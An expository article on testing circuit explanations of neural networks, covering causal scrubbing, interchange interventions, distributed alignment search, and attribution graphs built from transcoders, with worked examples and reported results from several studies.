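A network with two internal nodes is enough to show how a circuit can contain the right parts and carry the wrong labels. The network takes two bits, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $a$ AND $b$, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. A researcher claims that node $N_1$ carries $a$, that node $N_2$ carries $b$, and that the output node combines them. In fact, the network computes

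$$N_1 = a \text{ XOR } b, \qquad N_2 = b, \qquad y = N_2 \text{ AND NOT } N_1$$

where XOR is 1 when the two bits differ.

| $a$ | $b$ | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output is right for all four inputs, and the network needs both nodes. Fixing $N_1$ at 0 gives the wrong answer for (0, 1), and fixing $N_2$ at 0 gives the wrong answer for (1, 1). The circuit therefore passes ablation tests even though the label on $N_1$ is false.

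If the label is right and $N_1$ carries only $a$, we should be able to give it the value it has on any input with the same $a$ without changing the output. Suppose we choose that input at random from the two candidates, one of which is the original. The output correctly stays at 0 when $b$ is 0, but it is right only half the time when $b$ is 1. For the input (1, 1), for example, drawing (1, 0) sets $N_1$ to 1 and wrongly changes the output to 0. Over the four inputs, the network is right 75 per cent of the time. If the label is "$a$ XOR $b$" instead, the same kind of replacement never changes the output.

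### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research extended this kind of replacement to whole circuits in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The method is named for scrubbing away every causal relationship that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right. A hypothesis in their test has three parts: the network drawn as a graph of calculations, a simpler graph that people can interpret, and a map from each node of the simpler graph to a node of the network. The researcher may redraw the network, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it still gives the same output on every input in the dataset. Leaving part of the network out of the map amounts to claiming that it is unimportant.

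The algorithm then makes as many replacements as the hypothesis allows:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset. Its correct answer is the one used to score the final output.
2. Start at the output node. For each labelled node that feeds into it, draw a new input on which the label has the same value as on the reference input.
3. Treat the new input as the reference for that node, and repeat step 2 for the nodes that feed into it, working back to the network's input.
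4. For the unimportant nodes that feed into a labelled node, draw one random input and use the activations they have on it.
5. Compute forwards from these mixed values to the output and record the loss.

The average over many reference inputs is the scrubbed loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$. To put it on a scale, the researchers compared it with the loss of the intact model and with $L_{\text{random}}$, the loss when the correct answers are in shuffled order:

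$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}} \times 100\%$$

A perfect hypothesis scores 100 per cent, but the score isn't a true fraction, because it can be negative or exceed 100. In the AND example, suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The intact network has a loss of 0 and the scrubbed one 0.25. With shuffled answers, the output and the answer are each 1 a quarter of the time, so they disagree with probability $2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = 0.375$. The false hypothesis therefore recovers only a third of the loss. That is a fairer summary than "75 per cent correct", since a network that always answered 0 would also be right 75 per cent of the time.

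The test checks which inputs a node treats alike, not how the node encodes the difference. The label "$a$ equals $b$" would also pass for $N_1$, because it sorts the four inputs into the same two groups as "$a$ XOR $b$". Redwood Research considers the test strict enough to be informative, but not strict enough to exclude every wrong hypothesis.

### A network that checks brackets

The method was first applied to a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer, trained to decide whether strings of up to 40 brackets are balanced. On randomly generated strings, the model was 99.99 per cent accurate, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the answers raised the loss to 4.30.

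Earlier work had suggested that the model makes two checks. The first is that the string contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second is that, counting from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. The string "())(" passes the first check and fails the second at its last bracket. In the hypothesis, two heads carry the result of the first check to the output, and a third head carries the result of the second.

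| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads check for equal numbers, a third checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, with the source of the two heads' information specified | 0.55 | 88% |
| The second hypothesis, with the nesting check made separately at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
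| The same, with a corrected formula for the nesting check | 0.68 | 84% |
| All the details combined | 1.22 | 72% |

The researchers made their first refinement after looking at strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but start with a closing one. One of the two heads still signalled that these strings were unbalanced, so it had to be responding to more than the bracket counts. Adding the first bracket to the label halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. The researchers point out that they would not have noticed the mistake from the 88 per cent score alone. The two labels agree on most strings, so a slightly wrong label still scores well.

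The nesting check was harder to describe accurately. When the hypothesis describes it position by position, scrubbing draws a separate input for each of up to 40 positions, and a false alarm at any one of them is enough to make the head classify the string as unbalanced. If each position had an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm (an invented figure), about 55 per cent of balanced strings with 40 positions would fail ($1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$). The researchers traced part of the problem to a head in the first layer. They had assumed that it calculates the proportion of opening brackets from the current position to the end of the string, but it also gives some weight to earlier brackets. Correcting the formula raised the score from 77 to 84 per cent.

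The score in the last row of the table is misleadingly high. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so a program that always gave a 26 per cent probability of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed model. If this constant guess were the zero point instead of the shuffled answers, the combined hypothesis would score about −113 per cent. The researchers later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. The scrubbed model is still right on 82 per cent of strings, against 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced", but it is very confident when it is wrong, and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The researchers expected that adjusting the model's confidence would bring its loss well below that of a constant guess.

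### Induction heads under scrubbing

The second application was to the best-known multi-layer circuit in language models. In this circuit, a first-layer head marks each position with the token before it, and an induction head attends to positions whose mark matches the current token. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. The test used only passages of web text that ended in a token after which induction often helps.

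When the two induction heads received a different text than the rest of the model did, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of that difference, so they describe only what the induction heads contribute and aren't comparable with the bracket scores. The researchers scrubbed the inputs to the heads' queries, keys and values separately, then all together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
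|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Some first-layer heads keep their real attention in queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

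In the standard account, the queries and values come straight from the current token's encoding. But first-layer heads often attend to the current token too, which transforms its encoding in a predictable way that the second layer can learn to use. Accounting for this transformation fixed most of the problem with the values. The remaining errors in the queries and keys suggested that the heads match more than one token. For example, when "Dursley" appears a second time, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues' corrected measurements had also suggested this, because some induction heads relied on a head that attends to several recent tokens.

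The fourth hypothesis scored highest, but only because it left several heads unexplained. Some of these heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At "Democratic", for example, one head attended to every previous "Democratic" in the text. In the first layer this has the same effect as attending to the current token alone, because the copies have identical encodings. The researchers could therefore add a definite claim about what these heads do. This lowered the score by five points, but they preferred the new hypothesis because one that permits more replacements makes a more specific claim about the network.

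The method also helped find these refinements, so the final 86 per cent is weaker evidence than a score predicted in advance would be. The hypotheses were also mostly about the routes information takes through the network. Every node in the simple graph passed its input on unchanged, so the experiments tested which tokens and heads supply the information that matters, but didn't identify what each head computes from it.

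Variengien, who helped find the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, later tried causal scrubbing on it. He left the MLP layers intact on every path, as the original study had, and ran the heads outside the circuit on sentences with randomly chosen names. One of the developers of causal scrubbing has called the results on this circuit mediocre.

### Why the cost grows so fast

In an ordinary run, a node sends the same value to every later node that uses it. Scrubbing draws a new input for each use. Suppose $B$ feeds both $C$ and $D$, and $C$ also feeds $D$. The value of $B$ that goes directly to $D$ can then come from one input and the value that goes to $C$ from another. The effect is like splitting the network into a tree, with a separate copy of each node for every path from that node to the output. The researchers call this treeification. It makes the test stricter because it breaks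 any unlabelled correlation between the copies that the network might depend on.

The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of labelled nodes. If every labelled node reads from the input and from all the labelled nodes before it, and the output reads from all of them, then any selection of nodes, taken in order, forms a path. Ten nodes give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths, and 30 give more than a billion. Unimportant nodes don't need splitting, because one random input supplies all their activations. The combined bracket hypothesis therefore needed no more than 51 inputs for each run. In the discussion of the method, Redwood Research confirmed that the worst case is exponential in the size of the hypothesis and said it had tried several times to fix this. Detailed hypotheses about densely connected networks most need testing, but they also take the most computation to scrub.

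Detailed labels are also hard to test because few texts match them. Suppose a label records that one name appears at positions 12, 45 and 317 of a text and another at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one text in the dataset fits, so the algorithm has nothing to swap in and the label passes without being tested. Labels that take continuous values have the same problem, because the basic algorithm requires an exact match. A looser version allows approximate matches, but its developers hadn't settled several questions about how it should work.

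### False hypotheses that score well

The average loss can hide errors that cancel. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built a calculation that adds up a list of numbers but always gets a total that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. They then tested the false hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter, which lets scrubbing replace it at random:

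- Half the time, the replacement equals the original and the error stays at 2.
- In a quarter of cases, 1 becomes −1. The total falls by 2, which cancels the mistake, and the error is 0.
- In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on each list separately, which would immediately show that the hypothesis is false. They also warn that cancellation is more likely when the model performs badly, because replacements then have more room to improve some answers. The method did well on a calculation without a built-in mistake. They tested hypotheses with all 24 possible orders of addition on a graph that adds four digits. The correct order had no loss, and the loss generally grew with the number of incorrect steps in the hypothesis.

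Resampling can also make a hypothesis score better than it should in other ways. Some parts of a network, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, suppress a rule of thumb. On inputs where the rule works, these parts only hurt performance, so resampling them there makes the rule seem to explain more of the performance than it does. In the bracket study, the researchers split the information reaching the nesting head into several parts and drew each from a different string. The score rose from 77 to 84 per cent, although the hypothesis had become more specific and should have been harder to satisfy. Mixing the strings had diluted misleading signals that normally occur together. The researchers didn't accept the improvement as legitimate, and proposed letting an adversary require that all the parts come from one string. The hypothesis also permits this choice, which returns the score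 to 77 per cent.

Scrubbing also doesn't test how a node does what its label claims. If a node in the hypothesis is labelled "sorts a list", any part of the network that sorts lists will pass, whatever method it uses. A reply in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* notes that this limitation depends on how finely the hypothesis divides the computation. If the hypothesis breaks one sorting method into several steps and the network uses a different method, scrubbing those steps should damage the output.

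One early reader worried that the test sets the bar too high for calling something a circuit. The reply under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* was that the test only computes a prediction the hypothesis already makes. Someone who claims that a network has a certain structure can't easily dismiss the result when swaps that should be harmless under that structure fail. This is right about exact claims, but most researchers would call their circuits approximate, and the bracket network shows how small errors at many positions can add up to a large one. Researchers need a way to say how much approximation is acceptable, and the percentage doesn't provide one.

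A few months after publication, one of the developers wrote under Redwood Research's announcement that they no longer knew how to interpret the scores. A score of about 95 per cent would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but the scores they had could have come from explanations that were good enough to use or from ones too incomplete to be of any value. The developer suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. In a later retrospective, the developer wrote that the poor scores had helped persuade the organisation to give up interpretability research. Another researcher replied that similar tests had confirmed explanations of several toy models, including networks that do modular arithmetic.

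### Causal abstraction

Scrubbing makes only changes that should not affect the answer. In related work led by Atticus Geiger, researchers also make changes that should alter the answer in a particular way. They treat both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, in which one can set a variable and see what follows. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as translating the change first and then making it in the algorithm.

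Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They choose a base input $x$ and a source input $s$, run the network on $x$, and give node $n$ the value it has on $s$. They do the same to the matching variable $v$ in the algorithm, then compare the outputs. With $N$ for the network and $A$ for the algorithm, the interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{x,s}\big[\,N_{n \leftarrow n(s)}(x) = A_{v \leftarrow v(s)}(x)\,\big]$$

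In the AND network, suppose again that $N_1$ carries $a$. There are 16 pairs of base and source inputs. In the eight where the base has $b = 0$, the network and the algorithm both output 0. In the other eight, the algorithm outputs the source's $a$, while the network outputs 1 if the source's two bits are equal and 0 if they differ. These outputs match only when the source has $b = 1$. The network and the algorithm therefore agree on 12 of the 16 pairs, an accuracy of 75 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the correct label.

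*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the framework as a general theory of mechanistic interpretability that includes activation patching, path patching, ablation and causal scrubbing. In this framework, activation patching is already an interchange intervention, and the algorithm adds a precise prediction of the result.

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each of the two tests accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

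| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the labelled values | None | Any |
| Expected output | Same average loss as before | Whatever the algorithm outputs |
| Inputs mixed in one run | A separate one for each path | One base, plus a source for each replaced node |
| Comparison | Average over the dataset | Input by input |

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can each catch errors that the other misses. Scheurer and colleagues tried a model that should output $a$ XOR $b$ but always returns $a$, together with the false hypothesis that it returns $b$. Scrubbing accepts the hypothesis because both rules are wrong half the time, so their average performance is the same. An input-by-input comparison rejects it without any intervention, since for (0, 1) the model returns 0 and the hypothesis predicts 1. But treeification lets scrubbing create combinations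 of values that interchange interventions on the original network can't produce, and a hypothesis may fail only on those.

Both tests check only the final output, so they are weaker than the full definition of causal abstraction, which also requires the intermediate variables to match. If a network's output were constant, a hypothesis could describe any intermediate computation and still pass. Checking the intermediate variables would require an explicit translation from activations to the algorithm's variables, which interchange interventions were designed to avoid. Jenner and colleagues discuss a third approach that learns such translations and checks each step against the next, without following the effects through to the output.

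### Learning where a variable is

To run an interchange intervention, researchers have to choose which part of the network to change. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of early applications to language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers had to guess which parts of the network matched which variables, and a wrong guess could make them miss a structure that was there.

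Guessing is especially hard when a variable is spread over several neurons. Suppose two neurons have the activations $a + b$ and $a - b$. Neither activation alone gives $a$, but their average does. Take a base input with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which gives activations (1, 1), and a source input with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which gives (1, −1). Swapping in the first neuron's source value changes nothing, because it is 1 in both cases. Swapping in the source average while keeping the base difference gives (0, 0). These are the activations for $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, so the swap changes $a$ to its source value and keeps $b$ at its base value, as intended.

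Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and his collaborators introduced in 2023, finds such directions by training. It rotates the activation vector $h$ with a matrix $R$, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

$$h' = R^{\top}\big(M R\,h_s + (1 - M) R\,h_x\big)$$

Here $M$ selects the coordinates to swap, and $h_x$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source inputs. Training adjusts only $R$, not the network's weights, to bring the output after each swap as close as possible to what the algorithm predicts. This removes the guesswork, but training now optimises the same score that is meant to test the hypothesis.

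*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a search can go wrong. Suppose a network has three neurons, whose activations on input $x$ are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The output normally comes entirely from the third neuron. The first has no effect on it, and the second would have an effect but is always 0. Suppose we then replace the average of the first two neurons on a base input of 1 with their average on a source input of 3. The average rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so both neurons go up by 1, and the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, as if the swapped direction carried $x$. But the intervention took the source value from the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, and changed the output through the second, which is normally 0.

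Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 small for the indirect-object task and in the much larger GPT-2 XL for factual recall. One way to detect them is to remove the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, then repeat the swap. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 on every input, so the swap has no effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and want to keep. They attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions. Their reply doesn't affect the three-neuron example, which depends only on arithmetic. That example shows that a high score after a search doesn't prove that the network normally uses the direction found, but it doesn't show how often such searches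 are misleading in trained networks.

Rotations are a fairly restricted kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens without the restriction, and proved that, under mild assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm. The AND network gives a sense of why. No direction in its two nodes separates inputs with $a = 0$ from those with $a = 1$. But the map

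$$(N_1, N_2) \mapsto (N_1 \text{ XOR } N_2,\; N_2) = (a, b)$$

recovers both bits. Swapping its first coordinate and mapping back always gives the answer that the original, false hypothesis predicts, so the accuracy rises from 75 to 100 per cent. The network hasn't changed. The map now performs the XOR that the hypothesis left out. Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the indirect-object task at all, and reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent.

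Distributed alignment search allows only simple maps. This assumes that networks store their variables along directions, and a network that stored them differently would fail the test even if the claimed algorithm were right. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful check, because any accuracy it reaches there must come from the map. Causal scrubbing similarly lets the researcher rewrite the network in any way that gives the same outputs, even as a single table of its answers, so a score means little unless the researcher also reports how they rewrote it.

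## Tracing features through a simplified copy of the model

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can only test an algorithm that a researcher has already proposed. Attribution graphs help researchers find candidate algorithms by tracing how interpretable features influence one another as a model processes a particular prompt. The AI company Anthropic published its version in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models.

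One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The model may get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it may have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training text. Both routes lead to the same output, so finding out whether "Texas" is a middle step requires looking inside the model.

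### A copy with more readable parts

The neurons in Haiku's MLP layers are mostly hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a transcoder to imitate those layers with features that are easier to label. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's MLP and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the features' activations and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the imitated MLP output,

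$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. For an 18-layer research model, 10 million features were enough for an error of about 11.5 per cent.

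Replacing the network's MLP layers with the transcoder gives a copy called a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues tested copies of the 18-layer model, and the best one ranked the same next token first as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. Errors compound in the copy much as they do in a chain of one-layer readings.

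The researchers can't learn much from a copy that disagrees with the model half the time, so they correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the transcoder's error at each layer and position, and add these errors to the copy as constants called error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the model's rescaling steps at their values from that run. The corrected copy then reproduces every activation and output exactly, but it would do so even if the features did nothing, because the error nodes would supply whatever was missing.

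### From the copy to a graph

Freezing the attention patterns and divisors makes the effects between features linear, up to each feature's threshold. The total input to a feature $t$ is a sum of separate contributions, one from each earlier source $s$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is a sum over every path from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. In the attribution graph, the nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error nodes and the possible next tokens, and the edges are the contributions.

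Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 1.5 and the following inputs (all the numbers are invented).

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "Say a capital" | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "Dallas", directly | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error node | | | −0.1 |

The total is 2.2, so the feature is active. Without "Texas" the total would be 1.0, and without "say a capital" it would be 1.3. The feature would be off in either case, so it needs both inputs, which the contributions alone don't show. The threshold still matters when someone changes an input.

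A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. With $A$ now standing for the table of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the example, "Texas" supplies half of the rescaled input to the Austin feature and "Dallas" directly supplies 8 per cent. If "Texas" gets 80 per cent of its input from "Dallas", the total influence of "Dallas" is $0.08 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. Because the calculation uses absolute values, opposing paths both count, and a feature doesn't drop out just because its effects cancel. The inputs of the boundary detectors did drop out for this reason when Voss and colleagues multiplied weights.

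The default settings keep the nodes that account for roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, which is often still hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers therefore group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for completing the acronym, so they treat the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

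### Testing the Texas step

The simplified graph for the Dallas prompt contains the expected chain. Features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas", features for the word "capital" promote "say a capital", and both branches promote "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps here, but that a shortcut operates in parallel.

The graph describes the copy, so this conclusion needs evidence from the original model. The researchers calculated how changing the activation of a group of features would change the outputs of the original's MLP layers up to a chosen depth, then fixed those outputs at the new values and let the later layers respond. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.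 Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

The researchers then ran the same analysis on a prompt about the state containing Oakland and found a group of "California" features. When they substituted these for the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This test is the most informative because the two-step account predicts one specific new answer, while general damage to the model could produce almost any answer. Other swaps also worked, though some needed stronger changes when the new features did not represent a US state.

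The experiment shows that features for a state can determine which capital Haiku names, but not how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to get clear effects, so the researchers usually had to push them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. A change that large could override the shortcut even if the shortcut normally contributes most to the answer.

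Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is also automatic. Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the score of a token. Inhibiting A will almost always weaken B, because the intervention uses the same weights that the researchers used to draw the edge. A better test is whether C and the token's score also fall. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects.

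Arithmetic provides a second case, in which one can prove that a middle step is necessary. Suppose a single feature adds up separate contributions from two digits and is active when the total passes a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right is too. A feature that detects "the sum is 5" therefore can't read the digits directly. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, the middle step consists of "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These feed features for sums ending in 5, while a parallel branch estimates the size of the sum.

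Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit branch, left the size branch mostly intact, and changed the answer from 95 to 98. This result supports the claim that there are two branches, but it doesn't establish how the last digit became 8. One possible explanation is that the model used the remaining 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, but the model answered 91.

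The researchers could also check their labels for addition features by running all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99. They had mistaken the feature for "6 plus 9" for a feature for sums ending in 5 when they looked only at examples of ordinary text. The graph would still have contained the right feature, but that label would have placed it one step too late in the calculation. No equally exhaustive check exists for features like "Texas" or "harmful request".

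### Where the copy and the model part ways

To measure the method's accuracy more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They compared the graph's estimate of each feature's influence on later features with the size of the change the ablation caused in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. That is encouraging, but the automatic agreement on direct effects may account for part of it, and they did not compare whether effects were positive or negative.

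A tougher test made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original 18-layer model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The similarity fell over the following layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged much more. Transcoders with more features did no better on this test and seemed to do slightly worse, even though they reconstruct activations more accurately. The copy is therefore least reliable for long chains, which are where researchers most need help.

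The cross-layer design itself can change the path from input to output. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But in the layer-by-layer version, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features also reinforced each other along that path, and the cross-layer graph can't show this. If the original model does the same, the copy reaches "Denmark" by a different path.

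Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that their published cases come from those successes. Several kinds of failure follow from the way they build the graphs:

- Frozen attention. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The 2021 analysis of induction heads could explain this, so here the newer method is a step backwards. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly leaves out how the model picked 1945.

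- Error nodes. When a request for malware mixed up the case and order of its letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Nobody could trace the model's refusal back through them.

- Inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain a confident answer about Michael Jordan, one has to know why those features are off, but the graph includes only features that are on. The researchers found them by comparing Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin".

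- Features that are too narrow. Twelve prompts all led Haiku to say "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

Each of these graphs also describes only one prompt. The graph for the Dallas prompt may not apply to the Oakland prompt, let alone to a question with a different structure.

### A circuit that researchers already knew

Anthropic has released open-source tools for building the graphs and has used them to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Researchers at one of these, the interpretability company Goodfire, have also used a transcoder to study a mechanism that others had worked out without one, and compared the results.

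The mechanism is the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model must continue with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of two-digit numbers above the starting year and lower those below it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model. It selected influential features from the graph for 1711, varied the starting year over about 100 prompts, and calculated how much each feature directly promoted every possible answer.

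Goodfire's researchers saw similarities between many of the features and the known neurons, but also notable differences. In ordinary text, the most influential feature for the answer "18" was active just before larger years in a series, which fits a greater-than computation. But its direct effect was to promote answers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for year 11. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones and, in ordinary text, was active between opposites, as in "pros and cons".

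A simplified copy could contain a list of 100 features, one for each starting year, each promoting every later year. It would give the same answers as a mechanism that compares two numbers, but without making any comparison. Some of Goodfire's narrow features look like entries in such a list, and the researchers describe one of them as resembling a special-case lookup.

The experiment can't show whether the list describes GPT-2 or only the copy. The researchers chose the features from one prompt, while the 2023 study combined many, so some of the features may be specific to 1711. They measured only direct effects on the answer and made no interventions. The result is best read as a warning that a transcoder can find relevant features for a known task without fully reproducing the known mechanism.

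### Small changes in wording

If a feature's label describes what the model is computing, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning should usually leave the feature active. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested this in five families of open models, using published transcoders and sparse autoencoders. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym from the dictionary database WordNet, replaced all the content words before the target word, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after each change.

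Their measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 15 features score $15/25 = 0.6$. The table gives averages over each model's layers.

| Model and type of copy | One synonym | All content words | Rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
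| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In Gemma 2, replacing one word with a synonym changes five or six of the top 20 features, and rephrasing changes about half. Ladner and Althoff report reductions of 73 and 95 per cent, but these match the least stable layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, the worst case in their results. In one of their examples, a safety auditor sees features about cultivating a pathogen, then sees features about workplace culture after a small rewording.

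Some of this instability has causes other than the copy. Some features respond to particular words, so they should change when the words do, and a dictionary synonym may have a different meaning in context. The original models are also sensitive to rewording, so even a faithful copy should have some unstable features. Swapping in a single synonym changed the next token that GPT-2 predicted in 21 per cent of cases.

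Ladner and Althoff therefore measured the mismatch between copy and model directly. For a transcoder at one layer, they looked for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\|_{\infty} \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

where TC is the transcoder, $\mathcal{H}$ is a continuous region around the activations that the reworded sentences produce, and the norm is the largest difference in any single entry of the vector. Searching for bad cases gives a lower bound on $\delta$. Verification software gives an upper bound that holds for every point in the region, including those nobody tried.

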